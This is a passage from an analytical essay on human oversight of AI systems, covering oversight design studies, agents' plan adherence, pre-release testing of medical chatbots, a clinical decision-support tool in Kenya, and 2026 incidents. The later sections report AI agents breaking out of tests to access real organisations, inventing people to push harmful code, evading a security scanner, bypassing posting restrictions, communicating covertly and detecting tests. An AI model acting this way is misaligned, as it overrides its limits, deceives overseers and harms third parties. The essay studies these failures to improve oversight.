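Some developers manage the workload by having agents supervise other agents. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), one developer describes assigning agents to notice when another was "hung or stuck in place". Others had one agent review another's code and send it back until it was clean, then checked the result themselves because "agents and humans catch different types of errors". Agent review can catch mistakes that a tired person would miss, but the person often ends up reading one agent's account of another's work. If both agents rely on the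 same misleading settings file, the second may confirm the first one's mistake.

### Whether better design can repair oversight

Much of this evidence describes poor working conditions, and people can improve those. Defenders of human oversight can say that its failures show what overseers need, not that oversight is hopeless. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, adopt four conditions that an effective overseer has to meet:

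- She has the means to intervene.
- She knows enough to recognise a risk.
- She is in control of her own actions, and not exhausted, for example.
- She is motivated to do the job properly.

They then ran four workshops with 12 people who had experience marking students' work. Each participant had 20 minutes to oversee an AI model's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most started regrading everything themselves, which they found frustrating and afterwards agreed was inefficient. One remarked that the layout of the answers had made her fall back into old marking habits.

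On reflection, the participants preferred to check a selection, such as answers with zero or full marks, or tests that a student had only just failed. The selection determines which errors the overseer can find. If she checks only answers with full marks, she may find undeserved marks, but she will never find students the AI wrongly failed. The method that seems quickest to her could therefore make the final grades harsher on average.

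Faas and colleagues suggest giving the overseer a button to change a grade but none to accept one, so that she doesn't feel obliged to judge every answer. This might well make her more effective, but it would leave no record of which grades she had looked at. An auditor who wanted proof of oversight would probably ask for an accept button. The workshops can't show which arrangement catches more errors, because the participants built paper prototypes and the researchers didn't count how many errors the participants found.

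Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) later applied some of these ideas to people's jobs in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. Eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months. In that time, 159 students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, and each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. At that minimum rate, the tutors would cover 480 conversations in twelve weeks, so most of the assistant's work would go unread even if no two tutors read the same conversation.

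The tutors complained less about workload than about the repetitive task and not knowing whether their comments changed anything. After two months the researchers added five features, including a filter for choosing conversations, a page for sharing interesting ones with other tutors, and a way to message students. They also rewrote the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' comments.

| Problem | What changed | What the tutors reported |
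|---|---|---|
| Repetitive work | They could filter conversations | More interesting, though still repetitive |
| Isolation | They could share conversations with one another | A sense of community, but mostly equal or lower ratings for connection with others |
| Uncertain effect | The assistant changed once in response to their comments | A greater sense of competence for nearly all, but continuing doubt about whether their comments mattered |
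| Unclear aim | Nothing directly | Conflicting judgements and a wish for common guidance |

The tutors lacked influence partly because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of their comments before letting them affect students. Another course could decide differently, which supports the view that better organisation can repair oversight. The unclear aim is harder to fix. One tutor noticed that he saw opposite problems in different chats. No display could show the tutors how much help a student ought to get before trying an exercise alone. As Faas and colleagues say, somebody has to decide what the assistant should do and take responsibility for that decision.

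Several tutors enjoyed the work because they learned from the assistant. But an overseer who learns the subject from the system she is checking becomes less able to judge it independently. A hospital would face the same problem if it trained new radiologists on scans that an AI tool had already marked.

Giving overseers more authority doesn't automatically help either. Faas and his co-authors draw on a distinction between a person whose approval the process requires and one who stands outside the process and can correct it. Someone who routinely approves every action has a great deal of formal power but provides no oversight.

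The study shows how to make oversight more bearable, but it had only eight tutors and no count of the errors they caught, so it can't show how to make oversight more accurate. The two are probably related in the long run, since people who are bored and doubt that their work matters are likely to put less effort into it.

When Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Each of these properties would have helped the developer with the customer database. A boundary would have kept the agent out of the live records, a clearer request would have shown her the address, and a backup would have let her restore the 412 records after the first complaint. The clearer request would have helped only if she noticed the mistake in time, whereas boundaries and backups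 make oversight safer by requiring less of the overseer.

### What approving a plan tells the overseer

Approving every action is tedious, so an overseer may prefer to approve a plan at the start. A six-step plan is much quicker to read than a hundred commands. The value of that approval depends on whether the agent follows the plan, which is the question Suchman asked about people.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested this with three freely downloadable language models. Each model first wrote a plan for a task. It then worked in a common kind of loop, choosing an action, looking at the result and choosing the next, with the plan in view but not enforced. A program checked whether the model had carried out all the checkable steps in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between.

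| Test | Tasks | Runs that kept to the plan, by model |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household jobs in a simulated home | 22–27% |
| Mind2Web | Tasks on websites | 28–45% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 12–25% |
| WebArena | Longer tasks on simulated websites | 42–68% |

The agents kept to longer plans much less often. On the household tasks, they followed 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. A plan therefore gives an overseer the least assurance on complicated jobs, where she would most like to rely on one.

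Departing from a plan isn't always a fault. If the plan tells the agent to open a drawer that is already open, skipping that step is sensible. The copier's program similarly left out instructions that the user no longer needed. But the skipped step could also be the reason the overseer approved the plan. For example, she may have approved a database cleanup because its second step was to make a backup.

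Oota and colleagues compared the checking program with two people who judged 100 of the household runs. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the program scored 0.31 and 0.34 against the two people, who scored only 0.35 against each other. The percentages are therefore approximate. The disagreement between the two people is a further problem for oversight, since they had the whole record and still often differed on whether an agent had followed its plan. This fits Suchman's view that matching a plan to an action takes interpretation.

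Reading the plan more critically might not help much. A separate language model scored the household plans for quality from 0 to 3. In the ordinary loop, the DeepSeek model's plans averaged 2.84, and it completed 48 per cent of the tasks. With a different method, its plans averaged 2.53, but it completed about 91 per cent. The correlation between a plan's score and success on the same task never exceeded 0.18. A human expert might judge plans better than the model did, but a plan that looks good is weak evidence of a good result.

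An obvious remedy is software that makes the agent follow its plan. Oota and colleagues built four such programs, and for most models and tests at least one of them did considerably better than the ordinary loop. For an overseer, though, they differ in how much her approval would cover:

- The predefined program follows a fixed plan without changing it, so she can approve every step in advance.
- The sequential program revises the remaining steps after each result. She approves the first version, and the agent may carry out another.
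- The hierarchical program divides the job into smaller goals and gives them to separate workers, which produces longer plans for her to read.
- The search program writes several plans, carries out each one separately and keeps the best result. That is harmless in a simulation, but a company can't delete its customers' records three times and keep the best attempt.

The predefined program, which keeps most closely to what the overseer approved, completed between 52 and 56 per cent of the household tasks, while the hierarchical one completed between 60 and 84 per cent. The order varied on other tasks, and on Mind2Web the predefined program did best with one of the models. But on many tasks an organisation may have to choose between an agent that does exactly what the overseer approved and one that finishes the job more often. Vera and Simon thought that most good human plans also leave room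 for what a person finds on the way.

A plan can also be wrong about the world before the agent starts. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues gave four language models 50 tasks, ten of them impossible. A hidden set of preconditions and effects, much like those in STRIPS, determined whether each action was valid. The best combination of model and method solved 78 per cent of the possible tasks when the models wrote out a complete plan, but the best result was 40 per cent when they had to act step by step.

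Acting should have been no harder than planning, because an agent could have requested the same description, written the same plan and carried it out. But the agents mostly acted without checking the current state, and most failures came from an action whose preconditions didn't hold. They recognised fewer than 10 per cent of the impossible tasks as impossible, so an overseer could easily receive a confident plan for something that can't be done. The test was stricter than most real software, because one invalid action ended the attempt, whereas an ordinary program might return an error and let the agent try again. One of the four models was also fairly old.

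Oota and colleagues did not test any of the strongest models available, and stronger models may follow their plans more closely. A company can check how closely its own agent follows its plans by comparing a sample of approved plans with records of what the agent then did.

Until it has done so, it should treat a plan mainly as a statement of how the agent understood the request. Plans are still worth reading for that reason. If the plan for the customer database had included the address, the developer could have corrected the agent before it touched anything. Her approval would then mean that she and the agent agreed about the job, but it would not be a good reason to let the agent delete live records later without asking again.

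## Whether tests before release match the conditions of use

Before a company releases an AI system, someone usually tests it to decide whether people can use it safely. The results support that decision only if the test includes the features of use that affect the outcome, though it can omit the rest of the setting. Suchman's users struggled with the copier in a laboratory as others had in offices, because it was new to both groups. If she had tested it on the engineers who built it, they would probably have made perfect copies, and Xerox would not have learned about the trouble its customers had.

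Which features of real use a test should reproduce depends on what the test is meant to establish. A developer who wants to know the most damage a model could do may reasonably switch off its safeguards, but the results are then poor evidence of how the version customers get will behave. The tester also has to judge which features matter before anyone has used the system, and may leave one out without realising it. Some of the best evidence of how much this can distort a result comes from medicine, where researchers have tested the same AI models with and without their intended users.

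### The Oxford experiment

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help people without medical training decide what to do about a health problem. They recruited 1,298 adults, roughly representative of the British population, and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios. Each scenario described a patient's symptoms, daily life and medical history, and included irrelevant details. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they based this choice on.

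Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they all agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed answers, listed the conditions that each scenario suggested. Participants got credit for naming any condition on the combined list.

The researchers assigned participants at random to four groups. Three groups talked to a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) as much as they liked. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

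| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Chose the right level of care, given the full scenario | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

People who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which means it named one in somewhat under half of its answers. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a level of care. A developer who had tested only the models would have seen nearly perfect diagnoses and missed that people using the models did no better than people with a search engine, and did worse at naming conditions.

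Some of the models' knowledge went unused because participants told them too little. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the first message lacked necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant added more symptoms later. Participants also passed over good suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of conversations, but only about a third of the final answers included one. Models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, and 34 per cent of the suggestions were right. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7 per cent were right, so they chose hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

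The doctors who wrote the scenarios had already identified the symptoms that matter, which is much of the work of a consultation. A patient at home doesn't know which symptoms matter. The copier's help system also lacked much of what its users knew, but a language model can prompt users for missing information.

Bean and colleagues report that GPT-4o gave opposite advice to two participants who described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. It told one to rest in a dark room and the other to go to hospital. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, gives both participants' messages. Only the second participant wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever. Sudden onset is a classic sign of such a haemorrhage, so the model had some reason to answer differently. But it was wrong to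 reassure the first participant without asking how the headache had started, a question a doctor would have asked.

### How well simulated users stand in for people

Developers often replace human testers with a second language model that plays the user, because this is quick and puts nobody at risk. Bean and colleagues ran ten such simulated conversations for each combination of model and scenario, using their own scenarios. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than real participants did, and chose the right level of care in 57.3 per cent.

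A test that consistently overestimates users' scores can still be useful if it ranks the scenarios correctly, because developers can then see where users will struggle. In this test, simulated patients' scores were at best weakly related to real users' scores. When simulated patients scored ten points higher at choosing the level of care in one scenario than in another, real users of the same model scored only about two or three points higher, and that estimate was very uncertain. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one, whereas real people given the same scenario differed in their choices.

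Exam scores were no better at predicting how people would do when using the models. The models answered 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions, and sometimes scored above 80 per cent where people using them scored below 20 per cent.

The experiment also differed from real use because its participants were not ill. Ethan Goh of Stanford University told the New York Times that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Someone with a real stomach ache can answer questions the scenario didn't cover, such as whether it hurts more after a meal, but may also be too frightened or tired to read a long reply. Real patients could therefore do better or worse than the participants did, so the experiment is stronger evidence that testing a model alone can badly mislead its developer than of how often chatbots mislead patients.

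### Evidence about newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. OpenAI told the New York Times that it had phased out the model in the study, and that its current models were much better at answering health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. More questions should help with the symptoms users leave out, but the figure comes from the company and doesn't show whether users then make better decisions. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with newer models. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) has experts rate the models' communication skills, but it uses twelve of the original conversations.

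The nearest recent evidence comes from Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. In July 2026 they gave three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic first messages like those a patient might really send, such as a misspelled complaint about vomiting, which the patient blamed on food poisoning. Later messages revealed that this patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can be fatal. Across four cases, nine of the models' 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

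Hua and colleagues then added a short instruction to find out the urgent facts before giving advice. With it, none of the 12 replies began with self-care. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply, so the instruction got the models to ask questions first but didn't reliably get them to ask the one that mattered. Each case ran only once per model and condition, and the researchers chose cases that would show the problem, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common it is.

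Their method also shows how a test can give a model information that the model should have to ask for. In a fixed script, the patient mentions her diabetes in a later message even if the model never asks. The model can then reach the right answer by the end, and a score based on the final answer would hide its failure to ask. To address this, Hua and colleagues added conversations in which a simulated patient answered only what the model asked, although simulated patients have the weaknesses that Bean and colleagues found.

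A mismatch can also make a system look worse than it is. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026 and found that its advice wasn't urgent enough in 52 per cent of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated the test on five leading models, comparing the original format with messages written as a patient would write them. Accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher with the natural messages, and the models recognised the diabetic emergency every time. Forcing a model to answer with one of four letters caused some of the failures. Patients don't ask for a letter, so those failures reflect the test more than the service. But after a second, more faithful replication, the paper rejected the simple conclusion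 that natural conversation fixes the problem.

### An eye test in Thai clinics

Tests before release can omit physical features of the setting, such as a room or a cable, as easily as they can omit people. In the late 2010s Google developed a system that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for roughly 4.5 million people with diabetes, so a system that could do some of the specialists' screening was attractive.

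*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared the system with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The test matched the conditions of use better than most do, since the patients came from the population the system would serve. But every image was gradable, meaning clear enough to judge, so the test measured how well the system read usable photographs, not how often a busy clinic could produce them.

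Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. Poor lighting spoiled some photographs, weak internet connections delayed results, and nurses had to fit the screening around the rest of the clinic's work. A visit to a clinic would have revealed these problems, but testing on a larger collection of good photographs would not have, because none of them was an error in reading a retina. In NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, Beede likewise called for evaluation in real clinics before wide deployment.

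A larger field study ran at about the same time. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, followed 7,651 patients at Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7 per cent accurate in judging whether a patient had sight-threatening retinopathy, so it could work well outside the laboratory. But the study began well before Beede and colleagues published, so it isn't evidence that Google fixed the problems they found.

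The study also had more safeguards than ordinary screening. A retinal specialist checked every image, although the system was being used because specialists were scarce. Patients could be referred because their photographs were ungradable, which is safer than guessing but can mean an unnecessary journey. The accuracy figure doesn't count these journeys, which would be more common in a clinic where poor lighting made more photographs ungradable.

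### Tests that reached real organisations

Unlike the developers in Thailand, who knew what was in their test, some developers discovered in 2026 that they had been wrong about theirs. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, three in all. The two that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed.

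Each model's exercise was to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a related problem that the British institute found in its own testing the same month.

| | What the testers assumed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The models had no internet access, so every target was fictional | The connection was live, and some targets were real |
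| AISI | Agents would use the internet to fetch tools for the exercise | Some agents also used it against real people and organisations |

Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environments. Neither company knew that the internet connection was open. The fighter pilots over Iraq made a similar mistake when they relied on an order meant to keep friendly aircraft out of the zone. Anthropic had also told the models in writing that they were in a simulation with no internet access, so the models started with the same false information.

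This failure can be explained without a theory of plans. Someone could have discovered the problem by trying to reach an outside website from the test machine. Someone reading the records as they came in could also have discovered it months before the July review, since the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic lists both kinds of check among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

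AISI's testers had deliberately allowed the internet access. They had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. They ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to try to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

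AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. The test therefore relied on an assumption that no longer held. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison found the outcome unsurprising given the open connection and missing filters, and he is probably right that some agent was likely to go outside the test's limits. AISI says it did not anticipate how far the agents would go, which is also believable, because it had never seen a model try to manipulate real people in this way.

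Another mismatch in some of AISI's runs was an error in the instructions that led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the permitted limits. This may have encouraged it to look outside them, but agents in other runs had everything they needed and still went outside the limits.

These incidents show that testing a capable agent is also a use of that agent, with real consequences if containment fails. Both organisations tested the models without their usual safeguards, so the incidents don't show how the released products behave. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked what its models did. AISI now plans to justify each grant of internet access and to monitor tests while they run. It also says in its report that containment should not depend on a model choosing to stay inside.

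### What a model believes about the test

A language model, unlike a photocopier, may perform better because it is being tested. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* cites research in which models changed their behaviour when they recognised a test. If a model is more careful when it detects a test, its good results may not carry over to use. A test can therefore have the right tools, tasks and users and still differ from use in an important way, because the model may detect that its actions aren't real.

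Anthropic's six runs measure, on a small scale, how well models can tell tests from real use. The company could read the reasoning the models wrote as they worked.

| Model | Runs | What it concluded | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The target was real | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | It was still in a simulation | Continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | The target was real | Stopped |

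The models eventually reached the right conclusion in five of the six runs, but only one of them stopped. In two of the Opus runs, the model decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 at first suspected that it was on the real internet, then rejected the idea, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the scene was staged. It interpreted later signs of real activity as part of the simulation too, much as the copier user on a garden path took a warning as confirmation.

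Anthropic found these runs because something had gone wrong in them, so we can't tell from them how often models recognise a test in general. The company cautions against reading much into the better behaviour of its newest model, since each model had a different exercise. AISI could not determine when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and describes the evidence so far as mixed.

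Making tests more realistic is the obvious way to stop models from recognising them, but it also makes a mistake like the open connection harder for a model to detect. Anthropic points out that good cyber exercises contain realistic details, so a convincing target is little evidence that the model has left the exercise. Developers who want realistic tests therefore need to enforce the boundary on the network, where it holds whether or not the model can tell a real target from a simulated one.

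### Varying a test and taking it into the field

Supporters of testing can answer that most of these failures call for better tests. When researchers suspect that some feature matters, they can vary it and keep everything else the same. Mediafax's *AI îi face pe plac pacientului* reports a British experiment of this kind with five free chatbots and seven fictional patients, all with signs of a sleep disorder that needed medical assessment. Each patient appeared in two versions with identical symptoms. One accepted the advice to see a doctor, and the other played down the symptoms and resisted.

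The chatbots kept to the right advice in all 350 conversations with the agreeable patients, but in only 225 of 350 (64 per cent) with the reluctant ones. For a patient who had already fallen asleep at the wheel, the figure was 32 per cent. A test with only agreeable patients would have produced a perfect score. Simulated patients are a weak guide to how often chatbots abandon the right advice with real ones, but they were enough to reveal the problem, and a developer could now test for it before every release.

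Testers can also move towards real use in stages. Bean and colleagues recommend this once models succeed with scenarios, and the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* compares tests with real users to the clinical trials that medicines must pass. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes one such stage, in which Google's medical chatbot AMIE interviewed patients who had booked an urgent appointment at a Boston medical centre, while clinicians watched and could step in. The researchers analysed 98 conversations. The clinicians did not have to stop any of them for safety reasons, although they clarified something in five and flagged one invented statement.

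No safety stops occurred in 98 conversations, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That is acceptable when a clinician is watching and the patient is about to see a doctor. A public release would remove both protections, so the trial is much better evidence for running a larger supervised trial than for releasing an unsupervised product. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) uses a different design, in which people prepare for their own medical visits in Google's health app. Its three groups see the same screens, and only the chatbot's underlying instructions differ. This lets researchers test a single design decision on people with a real reason to care about the answers.

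AI products can change before the results of a field test are published. The Oxford experiment was published sixteen months after data collection ended, and by then OpenAI had withdrawn the model. Collecting the data took under eight weeks, and participants were paid £2.25 each, or roughly £3,000 in total. The doctors' time and the software cost more, but the scenarios are already written. A large developer could afford to repeat such a test before each major release.

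### What nobody could know and what nobody checked

Most of the failures here had ordinary causes. Anthropic could have checked, while its tests were running, whether the test machines could reach the internet, and Google could have checked the lighting in the Thai clinics when it prepared its system. Suchman's argument is therefore a poor excuse for such failures, although any failure in use can look like proof that no test could have covered it.

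The wording of a patient's complaint is harder, since nobody can list every way people might describe a headache. Testers can instead recruit a few hundred people, who will produce most of the common descriptions and show roughly how often a model misunderstands them. The sample will still miss rare descriptions, and its size limits how rare a problem it can rule out. This is a known kind of uncertainty, and a developer can reduce it by recruiting more people.

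Other conditions don't exist yet when the testers do their work. A customer may connect the model to software that hasn't been written yet. People may also change how they use a system as they get used to it. Claude Code users, for example, began to let it act without approval more often. A test before release can't include these later conditions, however large the sample. The testers can write down what they assumed about future use, as anyone writing a safety case should, so that someone can tell when the result no longer applies. AISI's decision to allow open internet access was reasonable for weaker models, but it would have been safer with an expiry condition, such as a new review before any more capable model was tested.

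## Finding and correcting trouble during use

Suchman argued that people understand one another by repairing misunderstandings as they talk rather than by predicting them. Similarly, failing to foresee an AI system's mistakes might matter less if an organisation can correct them soon after they happen.

Four things made it easy for Garfinkel's student to correct his wife when she guessed that he had stopped at the record store:

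- She said her guess aloud, so the mistake left a visible trace.
- He knew where he had been, so he could tell that she was wrong.
- He had the authority to correct her and didn't need anyone's permission.
- She hadn't yet acted on the guess, so there was no harm to undo.

Correcting an AI system takes the same things as correcting a mistake in conversation: evidence of the mistake, the knowledge to understand it, the authority to correct it, and time to act. In a conversation, one person usually has the knowledge and the authority, and hears the mistake as it happens. In an organisation, one team may hold the records, another may understand them, and a third may decide what to stop.

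### A second check in Kenyan clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes and warns of possible errors while the patient is still in the clinic. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The AI checks the clinician's work, which reverses the usual arrangement in AI oversight, but Penda's staff also had to find and correct problems with the tool.

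In 2019 and 2020 Penda added decision trees for common conditions to its electronic records. Within a year, and with the help of other improvements, its clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose to over 90 per cent, from a national baseline of 40 per cent. But these fixed rules covered few of the problems that patients brought in. The first version of AI Consult could deal with any case, but it gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in only about 60 per cent of visits. Like Suchman's copier user on a garden path, a clinician who hasn't noticed a mistake has little reason to ask for help.

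The next version ran automatically. A green tick meant it had found no problem, and a yellow bell marked advice the clinician could ignore. She had to acknowledge a red alert before going on, but she still made every decision. Penda kept adjusting the tool as staff found problems with it.

| Trouble | How Penda found it | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Advice came after the clinician had explained the next steps to the patient | Testing before launch | The tool ran as soon as she left a section of the record |
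| Too many red alerts about missing medical history | Testing before launch | A more lenient threshold for history, but not for missing vital signs |
| Clinicians waited in case a warning was coming | Testing before launch | The green tick |
| Slow responses when many clinicians used the tool at once | Watching clinicians at work | Engineers cut the average response to under three seconds |
| Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines | Talking to clinicians after launch | Coaching to write notes during the visit |

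The last change altered the clinicians' work instead of the software. A record completed after prescribing may satisfy an auditor, but a warning based on it comes too late to change the prescription.

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from late January to mid-April 2025. The 57 clinicians with the tool handled 20,589 visits in the study, and the 49 without it handled 18,990. A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. These are the results from March onwards, after a month in which clinicians got used to it:

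| Type of error | Visits with an error, without the tool | Visits with an error, with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

The error rates are approximate, because they come from combining the relative reductions with the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

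In the first month the reduction in treatment errors was only about 4 per cent, which could have been due to chance. Penda could see why, because the tool also ran silently for the clinicians without it and recorded the alerts it would have shown them. At first, 35 to 40 per cent of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so showing clinicians the alerts was making little difference. Penda then made the tool more reliable, had respected colleagues coach the others, and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. The figure fell to 20 per cent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40 per cent among the rest. The study can't separate the effect of better software from that of coaching, since both came at about the same time.

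A more basic weakness is that the doctors rated notes rather than patients, and the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes. A clinician who adds a missing detail may get a better rating even if the tool didn't change the treatment she gave. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its authors worked for OpenAI or Penda.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the same tool's effect on patients' health at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with anything from 45 per cent lower odds to 8 per cent higher. Clinicians with the tool again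 wrote better notes. The tool may still have helped some patients. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that it had led her to find signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home.

In the trial, experts judged the advice in about 92 per cent of 1,000 red alerts to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians had to acknowledge the alerts, but they followed the advice fully in only 20 per cent of cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. Penda had reason to let them decide whether to follow the advice, since the experts considered about 4 per cent of the alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

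Korom and colleagues report one case in which the tool's warnings may never have reached the clinician. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the first month. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another look at the child's breathing. At the time, the alerts did not always appear on screen, and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

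### A model withdrawn and restored

Penda corrected its procedure over many small rounds. In 2026 OpenAI had to stop and rebuild a procedure after internal use of a new model by some staff revealed failures that the company's tests had missed. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods.

In one task, the model was told to post its results only to the company's internal Slack channel, but the instructions for the benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a public site. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour getting around the restrictions meant to stop it. A new employee would probably have asked which instruction to follow. Earlier models had given up on posting the results.

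In another case, the model disguised its actions to get past a security scanner, and openly described doing so to the user and in its written reasoning. But OpenAI's controls judged one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable on its own.

After withdrawing the model, OpenAI trained it to keep track of its instructions over long sessions. It also built a monitor that checks where the whole sequence of actions is heading, which users previously had to judge for themselves. The monitor can pause a session. The user then reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

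Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports, without giving figures, that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to shut down every process it was allowed to stop on the machine, but the command timed out before it ran. Replaying known failures is a reasonable way to check a repair, but it shows little about how the monitor would handle a new kind of failure.

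OpenAI published this account on 20 July and said it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. On the same day, it traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, which had been running in tests that its monitors did not cover.

### Two breaches and how long they took to find

Besides the incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June, but nobody knew about it yet. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

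| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained unauthorised access | From 11 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, which disclosed an intrusion on 16 July | OpenAI, while reviewing old records |
| OpenAI knew of its own part | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the organisation | By 21 July | 10 September |
| The public learned of OpenAI's part | 21 July | 24 September |

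OpenAI could have found the trouble behind the Hugging Face attack much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents without permission, and agents using the internet when they should have had no access. In early July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team removed the access it knew the agents had gained and rebuilt the service, which also wiped their messages. The leaders handling the crash did not know about the message board or understand its significance, so when the service worked again, they thought the problem was fixed. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents were communicating and reaching the internet again.

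The agents also left plenty of evidence in their written reasoning. Some recognised that the activity was wrong and refused to take part. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but its investigators had already used hindsight to improve their monitoring, so the monitors it had in July might have done worse.

Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered its part when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Each company had been investigating its own half of the same event. They pieced it together much as two people clear up a misunderstanding, but did so a week after the attack.

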